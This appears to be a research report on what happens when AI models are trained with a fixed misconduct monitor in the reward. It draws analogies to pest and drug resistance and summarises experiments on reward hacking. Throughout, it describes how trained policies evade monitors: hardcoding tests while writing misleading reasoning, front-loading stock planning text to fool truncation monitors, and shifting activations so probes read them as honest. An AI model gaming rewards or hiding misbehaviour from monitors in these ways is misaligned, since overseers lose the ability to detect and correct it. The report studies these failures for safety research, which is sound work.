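# Managing Evasion When AI Systems Are Trained Against Fixed Monitors

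## Monitors in training and the comparison with drug and pesticide resistance

A monitor is any system that scores an AI model's behaviour for signs of misconduct. Developers use monitors to check models in use, and they can also include a monitor's score in the training reward, so that a model receives a lower reward for responses that look suspicious. The model may then stop misbehaving, or it may continue in ways that the monitor does not detect. Repeated use of the same insecticide or antibiotic creates a related problem, because it kills susceptible organisms and leaves resistant ones to multiply. Agriculture and medicine have several strategies for slowing resistance. It is unclear how far these strategies apply to model training, especially when the monitor is fixed, meaning that its parameters stay the same while the model changes.

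### A coding task with a monitor in the reward

Suppose a model has to write a function that adds up the even numbers in a list. The prompt includes two tests, which say the function should return 6 for the list 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 for the list 2, 5, 8. The training program runs the code on both lists and gives a reward of 1 if both answers are right. A general solution passes, but so does code that checks for these two lists and returns stored answers, though it would fail on almost any other list. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning the training reward without doing the intended task.

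In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), Anwar, Bakker and colleagues built a training environment on this plan from a public set of basic Python problems. The model sees two tests, and its task reward depends only on those. The researchers use a third, hidden test to check whether the code is general.

Now suppose a monitor gives each response a suspicion score between 0 and 1, which is subtracted from the reward. (The monitor in the Anwar experiments is a second language model that gives a yes-or-no verdict, and the model being trained gets a higher reward when the verdict is "not hacking".) Four responses might score as follows, using invented numbers.

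| Response | Task reward | Suspicion | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| General solution that works | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| General solution with a bug | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Open hardcoding | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Hardcoding that the monitor misses | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The monitor has removed the incentive to hardcode openly, but it does not distinguish the honest program in the first row from the hack in the last. On a hard problem, the hack earns more reward. If the model's honest attempts work 60% of the time, they earn 0.5 on average, while a hack that always passes the visible tests earns 0.9.

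Evasion is misbehaviour that receives a low suspicion score. Obfuscation is a narrower term for a change in the model's reasoning, output or activations that hides continuing misbehaviour. A weak monitor can miss a hack from the start of training without any obfuscation. Anwar and colleagues saw obfuscation develop on their Python task. The model hacked less for a while, then resumed hacking while producing reasoning that misled the monitor.

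### How the reward changes the model

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The model being trained is called the policy because it acts as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response.

Anwar and colleagues used a common algorithm named Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt, 16 of them in these experiments, and the algorithm compares each response with the rest of its group:

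advantage = (reward of the response − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If the four responses in the table form one group, their mean reward is 0.45 and the standard deviation is about 0.46. The working solution and the hidden hack then each have an advantage of about +1.0, open hardcoding has about −0.8, and the buggy program has about −1.2. The algorithm raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others, in proportion to the size of the advantage. In this group, it reinforces honest code and hidden hacking equally, and it penalizes an honest mistake more than an open cheat.

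GRPO can only reinforce responses that appear in a sampled group, so it cannot reinforce hidden hacks if the policy never writes one. Anwar and colleagues first fine-tuned their model on a small set of test-hacking examples so that it would produce hacks. Their experiment is therefore better evidence of what happens once a model hacks than of how often hacking would arise on its own.

Developers often add another term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which discourages the policy from moving away from the response probabilities of a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of the ratio between each response's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model. A coefficient, beta, sets the strength of the penalty.

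Suppose the reference model writes a hidden hack once in a thousand responses and otherwise makes honest attempts. A policy that wrote only hidden hacks would have a KL divergence of ln 1,000, or about 6.9. At a beta of 0.02, the penalty is 0.14, and hacking has a net reward of 0.76, compared with 0.5 for honest attempts. At a beta of 0.1, the penalty is 0.69, and the net reward for hacking falls to 0.21. A strong KL penalty can therefore hold back evasion that starts out rare, though it also slows honest improvement that takes the policy far from its starting point.

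### What a monitor reads and how it errs

A monitor can read the policy's output, its chain of thought (CoT), or its activations. The output is the finished program in the coding task, and in longer tasks it includes the actions taken along the way. The CoT is the reasoning text a model writes before its answer. Activations are the numbers that pass between the model's layers as it computes, and a small classifier that reads them is called a probe. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour. It treats monitorability as depending on both the monitor and the policy, so a more capable monitor raises it and more opaque reasoning by the policy lowers it.

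Chain of thought has drawn the most attention because models have often stated their intentions in it. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues) found that reading it could expose reward hacking far better than reading actions and outputs alone, even when the monitor was a weaker model than the one it watched. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) offers two explanations for why a model's reasoning appears there. On hard enough tasks, a model needs the written text as working memory, so it has to write out some of its reasoning. On easier tasks, a model may just tend to write out its reasoning, and training could remove that tendency without much loss of ability. The paper adds that even where the text is necessary, the incriminating part of the reasoning may stay out of it.

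Two rates describe a monitor's accuracy. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of bad responses that it flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of good responses that it flags. If 100 of 1,000 responses are hacks, and the monitor flags 90 of them and 45 of the 900 honest ones, its TPR is 90% and its FPR is 5%. Lowering the score at which the monitor flags a response raises both rates.

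The monitor's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate both depend on the responses it scores, and training changes those responses. Suppose that after training the monitor flags only 50 responses in 1,000. A policy that had stopped hacking would produce this count, because the monitor falsely flags 5% of honest responses. A policy that still hacked 100 times in 1,000 but had driven the TPR down to 5% would produce the same count, made up of 5 hacks and 45 honest responses. To distinguish the two policies, developers need evidence that played no part in the reward, such as the hidden third test or a held-out monitor whose score they never use in training.

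### Why developers might do it anyway, and why it matters now

Researchers disagree about whether to train against monitors at all. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* collects the main positions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, argued in 2022 that optimising against a detector of bad thoughts yields partly better thoughts and partly bad thoughts that are harder to detect. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, responds to this kind of worry by arguing that all training applies pressure to some imperfect proxy for good behaviour. Developers already train on outputs, and Nanda sees no fundamental reason to allow this but rule out training on a model's internals; the answer depends on facts that nobody has yet established. The post tentatively favours using some proxies in training and saving others for evaluation. The disagreement is largely about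 how much of the training pressure produces honesty, how much produces hiding, and what a developer can do to shift the balance.

Reward hacking is already common. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current systems as routinely taking unintended actions to score well, such as hardcoding test cases. In public lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment research at OpenAI who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, warned that models can notice when they are being tested and already adjust to what they believe the evaluator wants (Gibbs 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). Days later, Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*) reported his view that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even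 odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

According to the commentary *anthropic has some alignment problems*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, paused its highest-risk reinforcement learning because of the behaviour its training data were teaching. Developers can also put training pressure on a monitored channel by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic did this to the chain of thought of Claude Mythos Preview in about 8% of training episodes, and counts this as at least the second such incident at the company. A policy of never training on the chain of thought therefore protects it only as well as the developer's engineering enforces the policy.

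### Resistance and four ways to manage it

Resistance needs variation, selection and inheritance, but it doesn't require the organisms to understand the poison. In a large population of insects or bacteria, a few individuals may carry a gene that helps them survive a particular poison. The poison kills most of the others, and the survivors pass the gene to their offspring. After enough rounds of treatment, the poison no longer works on most of the population.

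Training against a monitor resembles the evolution of resistance. The varied responses in a GRPO group correspond to the individuals, the monitor's penalty corresponds to the poison, and the rise in a response's probability corresponds to reproduction. Farmers and doctors use four broad strategies against resistance, and each suggests something a developer could do. The counterparts in the right-hand column are this report's own analysis.

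| Strategy | In farming or medicine | Possible counterpart in training |
|---|---|---|
| Refuge | Leave an area or group untreated, so that susceptible organisms survive there | Leave the monitor's score out of the reward in some training episodes |
| High dose | Treat strongly enough to kill organisms that carry one copy of a resistance gene | Use a monitor accurate enough, and a penalty heavy enough, that partial evasion still loses |
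| Combination | Apply several treatments at once | Score each response with several monitors |
| Rotation | Change the treatment over time | Replace or retrain the monitor during training |

Cross-resistance can undermine the last two strategies. An organism that resists one poison sometimes resists another that works in a similar way, and a response that evades one monitor may also evade a second that reads the same text.

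### Earlier comparisons

In *Interactive Alignment* (2026), Sylvain Chassang of Princeton University compares AI agents with resistant bacteria. The paper studies populations of AI agents that trade with one another, revise their own written principles and compete to expand, so agents that send less of their output to humans tend to take over. Bacteria can pass resistance genes to one another, even between species, on small rings of DNA called plasmids, and Chassang points out that agents can share tricks just as easily through files, prompts and code.

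Two of Chassang's lessons from antibiotics apply to monitors. The first is that an agent can learn to get around safeguards too weak to contain it, just as antibiotic concentrations too low to stop susceptible bacteria still favour resistant ones. This resembles the case for a high dose. The second comes from the World Health Organization's practice of holding some antibiotics in reserve. Chassang proposes keeping the models used for monitoring and intervention ahead of those in wide deployment, so that the deployed population has had no chance to adapt to them. This resembles the case for a held-out monitor. However, Chassang is writing about agents loose in the world, not a single policy under training.

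Other researchers have drawn on evolution more generally. Korbak and colleagues warn that developers who use chain-of-thought monitoring to find and patch reward hacks may put "evolutionary pressure" on the reasoning across successive training runs, even if the monitor's score is never part of a reward. Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, let simulated models reproduce according to their scores on an alignment test. When a tenth of the available beliefs came from a cluster that scored well but did harm, deceptive beliefs made up about a third of the final population. The simulation assumes that such beliefs exist and score well, so it can show how they would spread but not how common they are in real models.

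In *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal started from the similar idea that selection never removes the misaligned agents it cannot detect. They hypothesized that aligned systems generally drift into misalignment despite selection by fixed and unreliable metrics. After reviewing the evidence, they judged this hypothesis probably false for current language-model agents but left open whether it would hold for more powerful ones.

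Chassang also notes that the bacterial analogy is limited because AI agents, unlike bacteria, can reason about the future. This is a serious gap for deployed agents, and Chassang uses research on insurgencies to fill it. The gap matters less for the coding task, because GRPO raises the probability of a hidden hack whether or not the policy planned to hide it. Unlike any pest, however, a policy that recognises the monitor could produce evasive responses far more often than would happen by chance.

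## How selection favours evasion, in pests and in trained models

In the equation biologists use to describe selection, a type spreads faster the further its success exceeds the average. The same equation describes an idealised form of reinforcement learning. With a KL penalty added, the equation gives the level at which evasion stops spreading.

### The replicator equation

Suppose a population contains several types of organism, and type i makes up a share p_i of the total. Its fitness, f_i, is the rate at which it multiplies. The replicator equation is:

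rate of change of p_i = p_i × (f_i − average fitness)

A type with above-average fitness spreads, and a type that is absent stays absent. With only two types, resistant and susceptible, the logarithm of their ratio changes at a rate equal to their difference in fitness, so the ratio grows exponentially for as long as that difference lasts.

*Impact of violated high‐dose refuge assumptions on evolution of Bt resistance* (Campagne, Smouse and colleagues, 2016) uses a version with separate generations to model insects on Bt crops, which produce insecticidal toxins from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis*. Each generation multiplies the ratio of resistant to susceptible gene copies by the ratio of their average fitnesses. If resistant copies leave twice as many descendants and start at one in a million, they are as common as susceptible ones after 20 generations. Starting ten times rarer would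 delay this by only three or four generations, because the time depends on the logarithm of the starting ratio.

This model averages fitness over treated and untreated plants, so a larger refuge reduces the advantage of resistance. The advantage also depends on whether one copy of the gene protects an insect and on which insects mate.

### The same equation in training

*Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an equivalence between populations and policies: the share of each type in a population can be read as the probability that a single agent acts in that way. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, work out what this implies for a toy policy that mixes several fixed behaviours. Behaviour i has a probability w_i and an expected reward r_i. Training can change the probabilities but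 not the behaviours themselves. Under a method called natural policy gradient, which measures the size of a training step by how much it changes the probabilities, the result is the replicator equation with reward in place of fitness:

rate of change of w_i = w_i × (r_i − average reward)

*Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) had already drawn the connection and built a training rule on it.

GRPO does not take exact natural gradient steps, and the ordinary policy gradient only resembles the replicator equation. The difference matters most when evasion is rare. With two behaviours, the natural gradient changes the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities at a rate equal to the reward gap. The equations in Barzdukas and colleagues imply that the ordinary gradient multiplies this rate by 2p(1 − p), where p is the probability of evasion. When p is one in a million, evasion starts to grow about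 500,000 times more slowly than the replicator equation predicts. Making evasion ten times rarer delays its takeover roughly tenfold, whereas in the insects it adds only a few generations. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar slowing in an idealised version of GRPO, which dividing by the group's standard deviation can partly offset. A real network shares its parameters among all its responses, so none of these formulas can predict how many steps a particular run will take.

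Chance also affects whether a rare behaviour appears during training. Barzdukas and colleagues ran their smallest experiment for up to 500 steps, each with 32 prompts and 8 responses per prompt, for at most 128,000 responses. A behaviour with a one-in-a-million probability per response would have about a 12% chance of appearing at least once in a full run.

The ordinary gradient also favours behaviours that are already common. Under the replicator equation, two behaviours with equal rewards keep their original ratio. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that under the ordinary gradient, if both earn the highest available reward, the ratio shifts further towards the more common one. In the coding task, a working honest program and a hidden hack both earned 0.9, so the gradient would favour whichever the model already produced more often.

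Rad and colleagues' analysis of noisy rewards found that wrong answers die out as long as the grader rewards right answers more often than wrong ones, and that noise only slows the process. When they trained a small language model to write Python with deliberately corrupted rewards, learning reversed at about the predicted point. By this analysis, a monitor that flags 90% of hacks and 5% of honest answers would make hacks die out if every kind of hack were equally likely to be flagged. Suppose instead that the monitor never flags one rare kind. On the monitor's verdict alone, that kind passes 100% of the time and honest answers pass 95% of the time, so it has a small advantage over honesty. As training removes the hacks that the monitor does flag, the rare kind makes up more of those that remain, and the monitor's TPR falls.

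### Where a KL penalty stops the growth

The best policy under a KL penalty is usually a mixture of responses, and a short derivation gives the proportions. Write π(y) for the policy's probability of response y, π_ref(y) for the reference model's probability, and R(y) for the reward. Training maximises

Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))

while the probabilities must add up to 1. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another cannot improve the total. The derivative with respect to π(y) must therefore be the same for every response, which means that

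R(y) − β ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)) = the same constant for every y

Solving for π(y) shows that it is proportional to π_ref(y) × exp(R(y)/β). The constant cancels when one probability is divided by another, which leaves the formula that GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use to compare any two responses. For an evasive hack and an honest answer, it reads:

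π(evasive) / π(honest) = [π_ref(evasive) / π_ref(honest)] × exp((R(evasive) − R(honest)) / β)

Physicists know this form as the Boltzmann distribution. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it on their own.

Suppose the reference model writes one evasive hack for every million honest answers, and the hack earns 0.4 more, as it did on the hard coding problem.

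| Beta | Multiplier, exp(0.4/β) | Evasive hacks per honest answer at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55 | About 5 in 100,000 |
| 0.05 | 2,981 | About 3 in 1,000 |
| 0.029 | About 1 million | About 1 |
| 0.02 | 485 million | About 485 |

Reducing beta from 0.1 to 0.02 multiplies the ratio of evasion to honesty by almost nine million. Developers often use much smaller values. GX-Chen and colleagues call 0.001 common, and Zhou and Tao (2026) trained coding models with 0.0001 in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*. With values this small, the optimum is almost entirely evasive even if evasion starts out extremely rare, though a training run may end long before reaching that optimum.

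The calculation uses a fixed gap of 0.4, which assumes that training cannot make honest attempts succeed more often. If the policy learned to solve the problem honestly every time, both kinds of response would earn 0.9. The multiplier would then be 1 at any beta, and evasion would stay at one in a million. Teaching the model to do the task therefore reduces selection for evasion, which is strongest on tasks beyond the model's ability.

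Adding the penalty to the replicator equation shows how training would approach this optimum:

rate of change of ln(ratio) = reward gap − β × (ln(ratio) − ln(reference ratio))

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* analyses training without a penalty, where the logarithm of the ratio between two outcomes' probabilities keeps changing at a rate proportional to their reward gap. With a penalty for moving away from the reference model, the logarithm of the ratio of evasion to honesty starts rising at that rate, then slows as the policy moves away. It stops once it has risen by the reward gap divided by beta, the weight of the penalty. For a reward gap of 0.4, that limit is 4 at a beta of 0.1 and 20 at a beta of 0.02. Evasion that starts at one in a million needs a rise of 13.8 to become as likely as honesty, so it can get there at the lower beta but not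 at the higher one.

### What corresponds to what

Each term in the last equation has a rough counterpart in the evolution of resistance. The matching is this report's own analysis.

| Term | In training | In pests |
|---|---|---|
| Reference ratio | How often the model evades before monitored training | Initial frequency of the resistance gene |
| Reward gap | How much more evasion earns than honesty | Strength of selection |
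| Pull of the KL penalty | Return towards the reference model's behaviour | Inflow of susceptible organisms |

Field evidence suggests that the starting frequency of resistance matters a great deal. Campagne and colleagues cite a review of monitored pest populations in which resistance evolved rapidly mainly where the gene for it was already common enough to detect. They add that some populations with a fairly high starting frequency stayed susceptible where farmers left more than 40% of the crop area as refuge. Training with a weak KL penalty similarly leaves little margin for evasion already present in the reference model.

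The comparison between the KL penalty and an inflow of insects is the loosest of the three. The penalty pulls harder as the policy moves further from the reference model, whereas the inflow from a refuge doesn't depend on how resistant the insects in the treated fields have become. Refuge insects can also acquire resistance genes by interbreeding, but the reference model usually stays fixed. The penalty pulls the policy towards whatever the reference model does, so if that model already hacks, the penalty preserves some of its hacking.

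### Where the likeness fails

Pest control has no counterpart to a model's honest answer. Farmers want fewer insects of every kind, and a susceptible insect is useful to them only because it dilutes resistance. The closest match to a susceptible insect is an open hack, which the monitor catches. A developer wants neither open hacks nor hacks that evade the monitor, so preserving open hacks has no value in itself. Because the developer can promote honest answers instead, training can succeed in a way that pest control cannot.

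A policy is a single set of weights, so it has no separate honest population to breed with an evasive one, as pests can have. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, apply the idea of selection to "cognitive patterns", which are computations inside one network that influence its actions. Training strengthens the patterns behind well-rewarded behaviour. Mallen and Shlegeris expect patterns that help across many situations to gain more than narrow habits, much as a language model learns general rules of text more readily than it memorises passages. If so, training against one monitor on many kinds of task might produce a general tendency to satisfy monitors.

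Selection on one task can therefore change behaviour on another, whereas resistance reaches a new field only when insects carry it there or it evolves again. Barzdukas and colleagues fine-tuned a small model to imitate two invented characters. Alice answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and Bob did the reverse, although the questions were otherwise identical. Rewarding correct answers to A questions raised accuracy on them from 40% to 63%, but accuracy on B questions fell from 40% to zero because training had selected Alice. A 27-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. The researchers built the link between the tasks into the model, so the experiment shows that carry-over can happen, but not how often it arises naturally. Honesty learned on one task could carry over to others in the same way.

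Training can also produce evasion by combining simpler habits. Suppose a hidden hack requires two independent habits, each appearing in one response in a thousand. They occur together only once in a million responses, but a run of 128,000 responses would contain each habit about 128 times. If either habit raises the reward on its own, training can make both common, and the combination will then appear regularly; otherwise it stays rare. Sexual reproduction can also combine resistance genes, but every GRPO update draws on many responses at once and changes parameters they all share. The starting frequency of a complete evasive response may therefore understate the risk.

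Unlike farmers, developers can save the weights, inspect them, return to an earlier version and run the same training again. Zhou and Tao trained three policies against one monitor with identical settings apart from the random seed. One ended with hacks in 16% of its responses, and the other two in 88% and 94%. A rerun may therefore avoid the worst outcome, but the developer needs a way to recognise which run has done so. The monitor's median score was zero in all three runs, and the difference showed only in hidden tests. Choosing the run with the lowest monitor score would add another round of selection for evasion.

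A policy that knows it is monitored may start out evading more often than one time in a million. Barzdukas and colleagues point to evidence that some models already reason about how a grader is likely to score them. With a reward gap of 0.4 and a beta of 0.1, evasion that starts at one in a million rises only to 5 in 100,000. If the reference model already evades once for every ten honest answers, the same settings produce more than five evasive hacks per honest answer. The selection model explains little about how such a policy would reason. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges that the original post left out how reflection and deliberation affect a model's motivations.

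### Sampled responses and gradients through the monitor

When the monitor's score enters training only as part of the reward, the training algorithm gets no information about how the monitor produced that score, and it can reinforce only responses the policy has already generated. This is the closest parallel to natural selection, and it suggests that a method that generates fewer new responses should lead to less evasion.

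*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) provides evidence for this. Cundy and Gleave used a lie detector to help label 65,000 pairs of truthful and deceptive responses, ranking undetected lies above the truth and the truth above detected lies. They then trained some policies with GRPO, which generated new responses and scored them with a reward model trained on the labels. They trained others with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learned from the existing pairs without generating new responses. When the detector missed more than about a quarter of lies, GRPO policies lied in over 85% of their responses. DPO policies lied in less than 25% of theirs at realistic detection rates. Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference mainly to exploration. DPO often optimises less effectively, which may explain part of the gap, but they note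 that the usual difference is much smaller.

Developers can also connect a monitor to training more directly. A probe calculates its score from the model's activations, so the score can be part of the quantity that training minimises. The training algorithm can then work out which parameter changes would lower the score and make them, even if no sampled response has scored well yet. Pest evolution has no equivalent, because mutations are not directed at a poison's weak points.

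Zhou and Tao used a probe in this way as well as in the reward, and all three of their probe-trained policies ended up hacking in at least 95% of responses. However, the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of the gradient, because the policies were in effect training without a monitor. The probe had worked when it read activations at the end of the code, but during training it read them at a later point, where its score was almost zero from the first recorded step.

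Gradients through a probe also weaken the protection of a KL penalty. The penalty depends on the probabilities of responses, so it does not rise when activations change but those probabilities stay the same. A policy could keep writing the same hacks, at the same rate, while its activations moved to a region that the probe scores as honest. It would not need to produce evasive text, so the rarity of such text in the reference model would not prevent the evasion.

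## What happens when a fixed monitor is part of the reward

A monitor that catches most misbehaviour at the start of training may catch very little by the end. A falling detection rate has three possible causes and does not show which one is responsible.

Selection against the monitor happens when the monitor's score is part of the reward, because misbehaviour that the monitor misses then receives a higher reward than misbehaviour it catches. Drift happens when the model's chain of thought (CoT) stops matching what the model does during ordinary training on a task, with no monitor in the reward. Spillover happens when developers penalise signs of misconduct only in the final output, and those signs also disappear from the CoT.

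Only selection against the monitor is resistance in the strict sense. The monitor's penalty favors evasive responses, as an insecticide favors resistant insects. Drift is more like a pest becoming harder to control in an unsprayed field. In spillover, a penalty does drive the change, but the CoT monitor that stops working was never part of the reward. This comparison is the report's own analysis. Refuges, high doses, combinations and rotation all act on the pressure that a treatment creates, so they offer no obvious remedy for a change that happens without that pressure.

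Several groups had reported selection against CoT monitors by 2025. According to Zhou and Tao's summary of this work, penalising a model based on a CoT monitor's score can suppress the visible evidence of misbehaviour faster than the misbehaviour itself. Experiments from 2026 make it possible to judge how much each cause contributes.

### Three tasks and four rewards

Anwar and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion parameters on the Python task described earlier and two others. In one, BigMath, the model answers hard mathematics problems, and a deliberate flaw makes the grader accept any negative number as well as the right answer. The researchers kept only problems that a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters solved less than 10% of the time, and they hinted in the prompt that negative answers get more reward. In the other, the model translates a mathematical statement from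 English into Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs. The grader checks only that the translation compiles, so a trivially true statement unrelated to the original also passes. A second language model judges whether the translation is faithful, but the ordinary task reward does not include its verdict.

The fixed monitor is another 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, which reads the prompt and the CoT but never the output. On the Python task, code that passes both visible tests earns 1, and the monitor's verdict adds or subtracts 1. This penalty is heavier than in the earlier invented example. A detected hack earns 0, less than the 1 earned by an honest failure that the monitor approves. An undetected hack still earns 2, the same as a working honest solution.

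Anwar and colleagues compared four rewards. The first was the task reward alone, and the second added the monitor's verdict. The third also added a "mutual information" term, which rewards a CoT that makes the output easier to predict. The fourth replaced that term with an "oracle" term, which uses the hidden check to reward any CoT that leads the monitor to the correct verdict. The table gives percentages averaged over the last 100 steps of three runs (two for Lean 4). True success means passing both the visible and hidden checks.

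| Task | Reward | Hacking | Monitor accuracy | True success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Task only | 96 | 92 | 3 |
| Python | Task + monitor | 72 | 28 | 25 |
| Python | Task + monitor + mutual information | 12 | 89 | 71 |
| Python | Task + monitor + oracle | 5 | 94 | 79 |
| BigMath | Task only | 99 | 32 | 1 |
| BigMath | Task + monitor | 97 | 6 | 1 |
| BigMath | Task + monitor + mutual information | 1 | 94 | 19 |
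| BigMath | Task + monitor + oracle | 1 | 94 | 26 |
| Lean 4 | Task only | 85 | 16 | 14 |
| Lean 4 | Task + monitor | 98 | 1 | 1 |
| Lean 4 | Task + monitor + mutual information | 26 | 51 | 23 |
| Lean 4 | Task + monitor + oracle | 6 | 81 | 32 |

The fall in hacking on the Python task lasted for about the first 400 of 1,500 steps, so a developer who stopped at step 400 would have recorded a success. By the end, 72% of responses involved hacking, compared with 96% in the runs without the monitor.

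The evasive policies still wrote readable reasoning. A separate language model rated each CoT from 0 to 4 for how easily a person could follow it, and policies trained against the monitor scored at least 3.95 on all three tasks. On the Python task they also wrote the longest reasoning of any group, so neither length nor readability is a useful sign of honesty.

On BigMath and Lean 4, the monitor missed most hacks even when its verdict was not part of the reward. The model wrote what looked like a genuine attempt, with correct intermediate steps, then gave an answer that exploited the flaw. The two additional reward terms kept hacking much lower, which shows that including a fixed monitor in the reward need not lead to evasion. However, the oracle term depends on correct labels, and a developer who had those for every response would have little need for a monitor.

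### How much of the loss the monitor caused

The accuracy figures are hard to interpret because the hacking rate differs so much between runs. A monitor that approved every response would be right about every response that wasn't a hack, so its accuracy would be 100% minus the hacking rate. The next table compares this baseline, calculated for this report, with the accuracy that Anwar and colleagues measured.

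| Task and reward | Accuracy if the monitor approved everything | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Python, task only | 4 | 92 |
| Python, task + monitor | 28 | 28 |
| BigMath, task only | 1 | 32 |
| BigMath, task + monitor | 3 | 6 |
| Lean 4, task only | 15 | 16 |
| Lean 4, task + monitor | 2 | 1 |

On the Python task, the monitor caught nearly all hacks when it was outside the reward. Inside the reward, it ended up no more accurate than a monitor that approved everything. The two sets of runs differed only in the monitor's reward, so selection against the monitor probably explains the drop. On BigMath, drift had already cut detection to about a third of hacks, and selection removed most of the remaining detection. On Lean 4, the monitor was barely better than blanket approval even outside the reward. It had little ability left to lose, so its further fall from 16% to 1% mostly reflects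 the rise in hacking.

The 92% on the Python task also needs careful interpretation, because the monitor is instructed to treat a student who does not outline a general solution as a hacker. Policies trained on the task reward alone wrote sparse reasoning, which scored 0.8 out of 4 for completeness, so the monitor could have flagged many of their hacks without any stated intention to hack. A policy could then satisfy the monitor by describing a general solution and submitting something else.

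Adding the monitor made hacking more common on Lean 4, and false alarms may be part of the reason. Anwar and colleagues repeated the Lean 4 experiment with Gemma 4, a 12-billion-parameter model. Early in the monitored runs, fewer than 6% of responses were hacks, but the monitor was wrong about 32% of responses, so it must have wrongly flagged more than a quarter of the responses that were not hacks. These false alarms lowered the reward for honest attempts, which already often failed to compile, and by the end 98% of responses were hacks.

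The Python result held for three other models, and also when a Llama model replaced the Qwen monitor. The Llama monitor's results on BigMath were more mixed. With its original instructions, it wrongly flagged 53% of genuine attempts. The researchers rewrote the instructions to describe the grader's flaw and require clear evidence of exploitation, which reduced false alarms to 13%. Two of the three runs trained against this monitor stayed mostly honest, but by the end of the third, nearly all responses were hacks that the monitor missed. The better instructions seem to have made honest runs more likely, but writing them required knowing the hack in advance.

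### One readout, very different behaviour

Such variation between runs is central to Zhou and Tao's experiments. They first tested four monitors on saved responses, as a careful developer might. The 256 responses came from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model that had learned to hardcode the visible test in a similar Python task. Half were hacks, and half passed the hidden tests.

The researchers measured each monitor by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen hack receives a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest response. A perfect monitor scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. To qualify for use in training, a monitor had to score at least 0.65, with a 95% confidence interval entirely above 0.5. A probe scored 0.78, and two monitors based on truncated reasoning scored 0.75 and 0.73. A language model that judged the full response scored 0.51, too low to qualify.

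The truncation monitors rely on the idea that a policy can give a hardcoded answer immediately but has to work out a general solution. One of them cuts the reasoning at five points, has the policy write four answers from each shortened version, and counts how often these match the policy's final answer. Frequent early matches raise the suspicion score. A version that uses less compute cuts the reasoning only once, a quarter of the way through.

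Zhou and Tao then trained three policies against each monitor for 120 steps, changing only the random seed. The figures below are the percentage of final responses that hacked.

| Monitor in training | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 95 | 97 | 96 |
| Truncation, five cuts | 16 | 94 | 88 |
| Truncation, one cut | 93 | 13 | 9 |

The median suspicion score was zero at the end of all six truncation runs. With the one-cut monitor, runs that hacked more had lower average scores, when they should have had higher ones. The average was 0.02 in the run that hacked 93% of the time, and 0.13 and 0.15 in the runs that hacked 13% and 9% of the time.

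The hacking policies had learned to open with stock planning text. In one run, all 128 final responses began with almost the same sentence, and nearly all of the hacks still hardcoded the visible test. The hardcoded answer now came after the early cuts, so the monitor detected no early commitment. Training could easily reward this change because the penalty applied only to responses that committed earlier than their group's average. A group whose responses all committed at the same point received no penalty. A monitor that compared responses with a fixed standard would have made this evasion harder, though a policy could still delay its answer.

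The seed set the policy's starting parameters and the random choices made while it wrote responses. Both can affect whether a rare behaviour appears early enough for training to reinforce it. The decision to stop at step 120 was also arbitrary. Hacking became dominant at steps 40, 54 and 96 in three of the six truncation runs, and might have done so in the other three if training had continued. Zhou and Tao therefore describe those runs as mixed and do not claim that the monitors controlled them.

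Three runs per monitor are enough to show that both outcomes occur, but too few to establish how often each occurs or to rank the monitors. Zhou and Tao note that even if one monitor had stayed mixed in all three runs and another in none, a standard significance test would give p = 0.1. They also discarded and reran one run with the one-cut monitor because the policy had collapsed into code that failed even the visible test.

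The probe's score was almost zero throughout training, so the probe runs are not evidence of evasion. The program added a fixed question about whether the response was truthful, with the answer "Yes", and then read the probe at a later position than the one where the probe had passed its test. A developer could catch this kind of mistake before training by scoring a few known hacks at the position that training will use.

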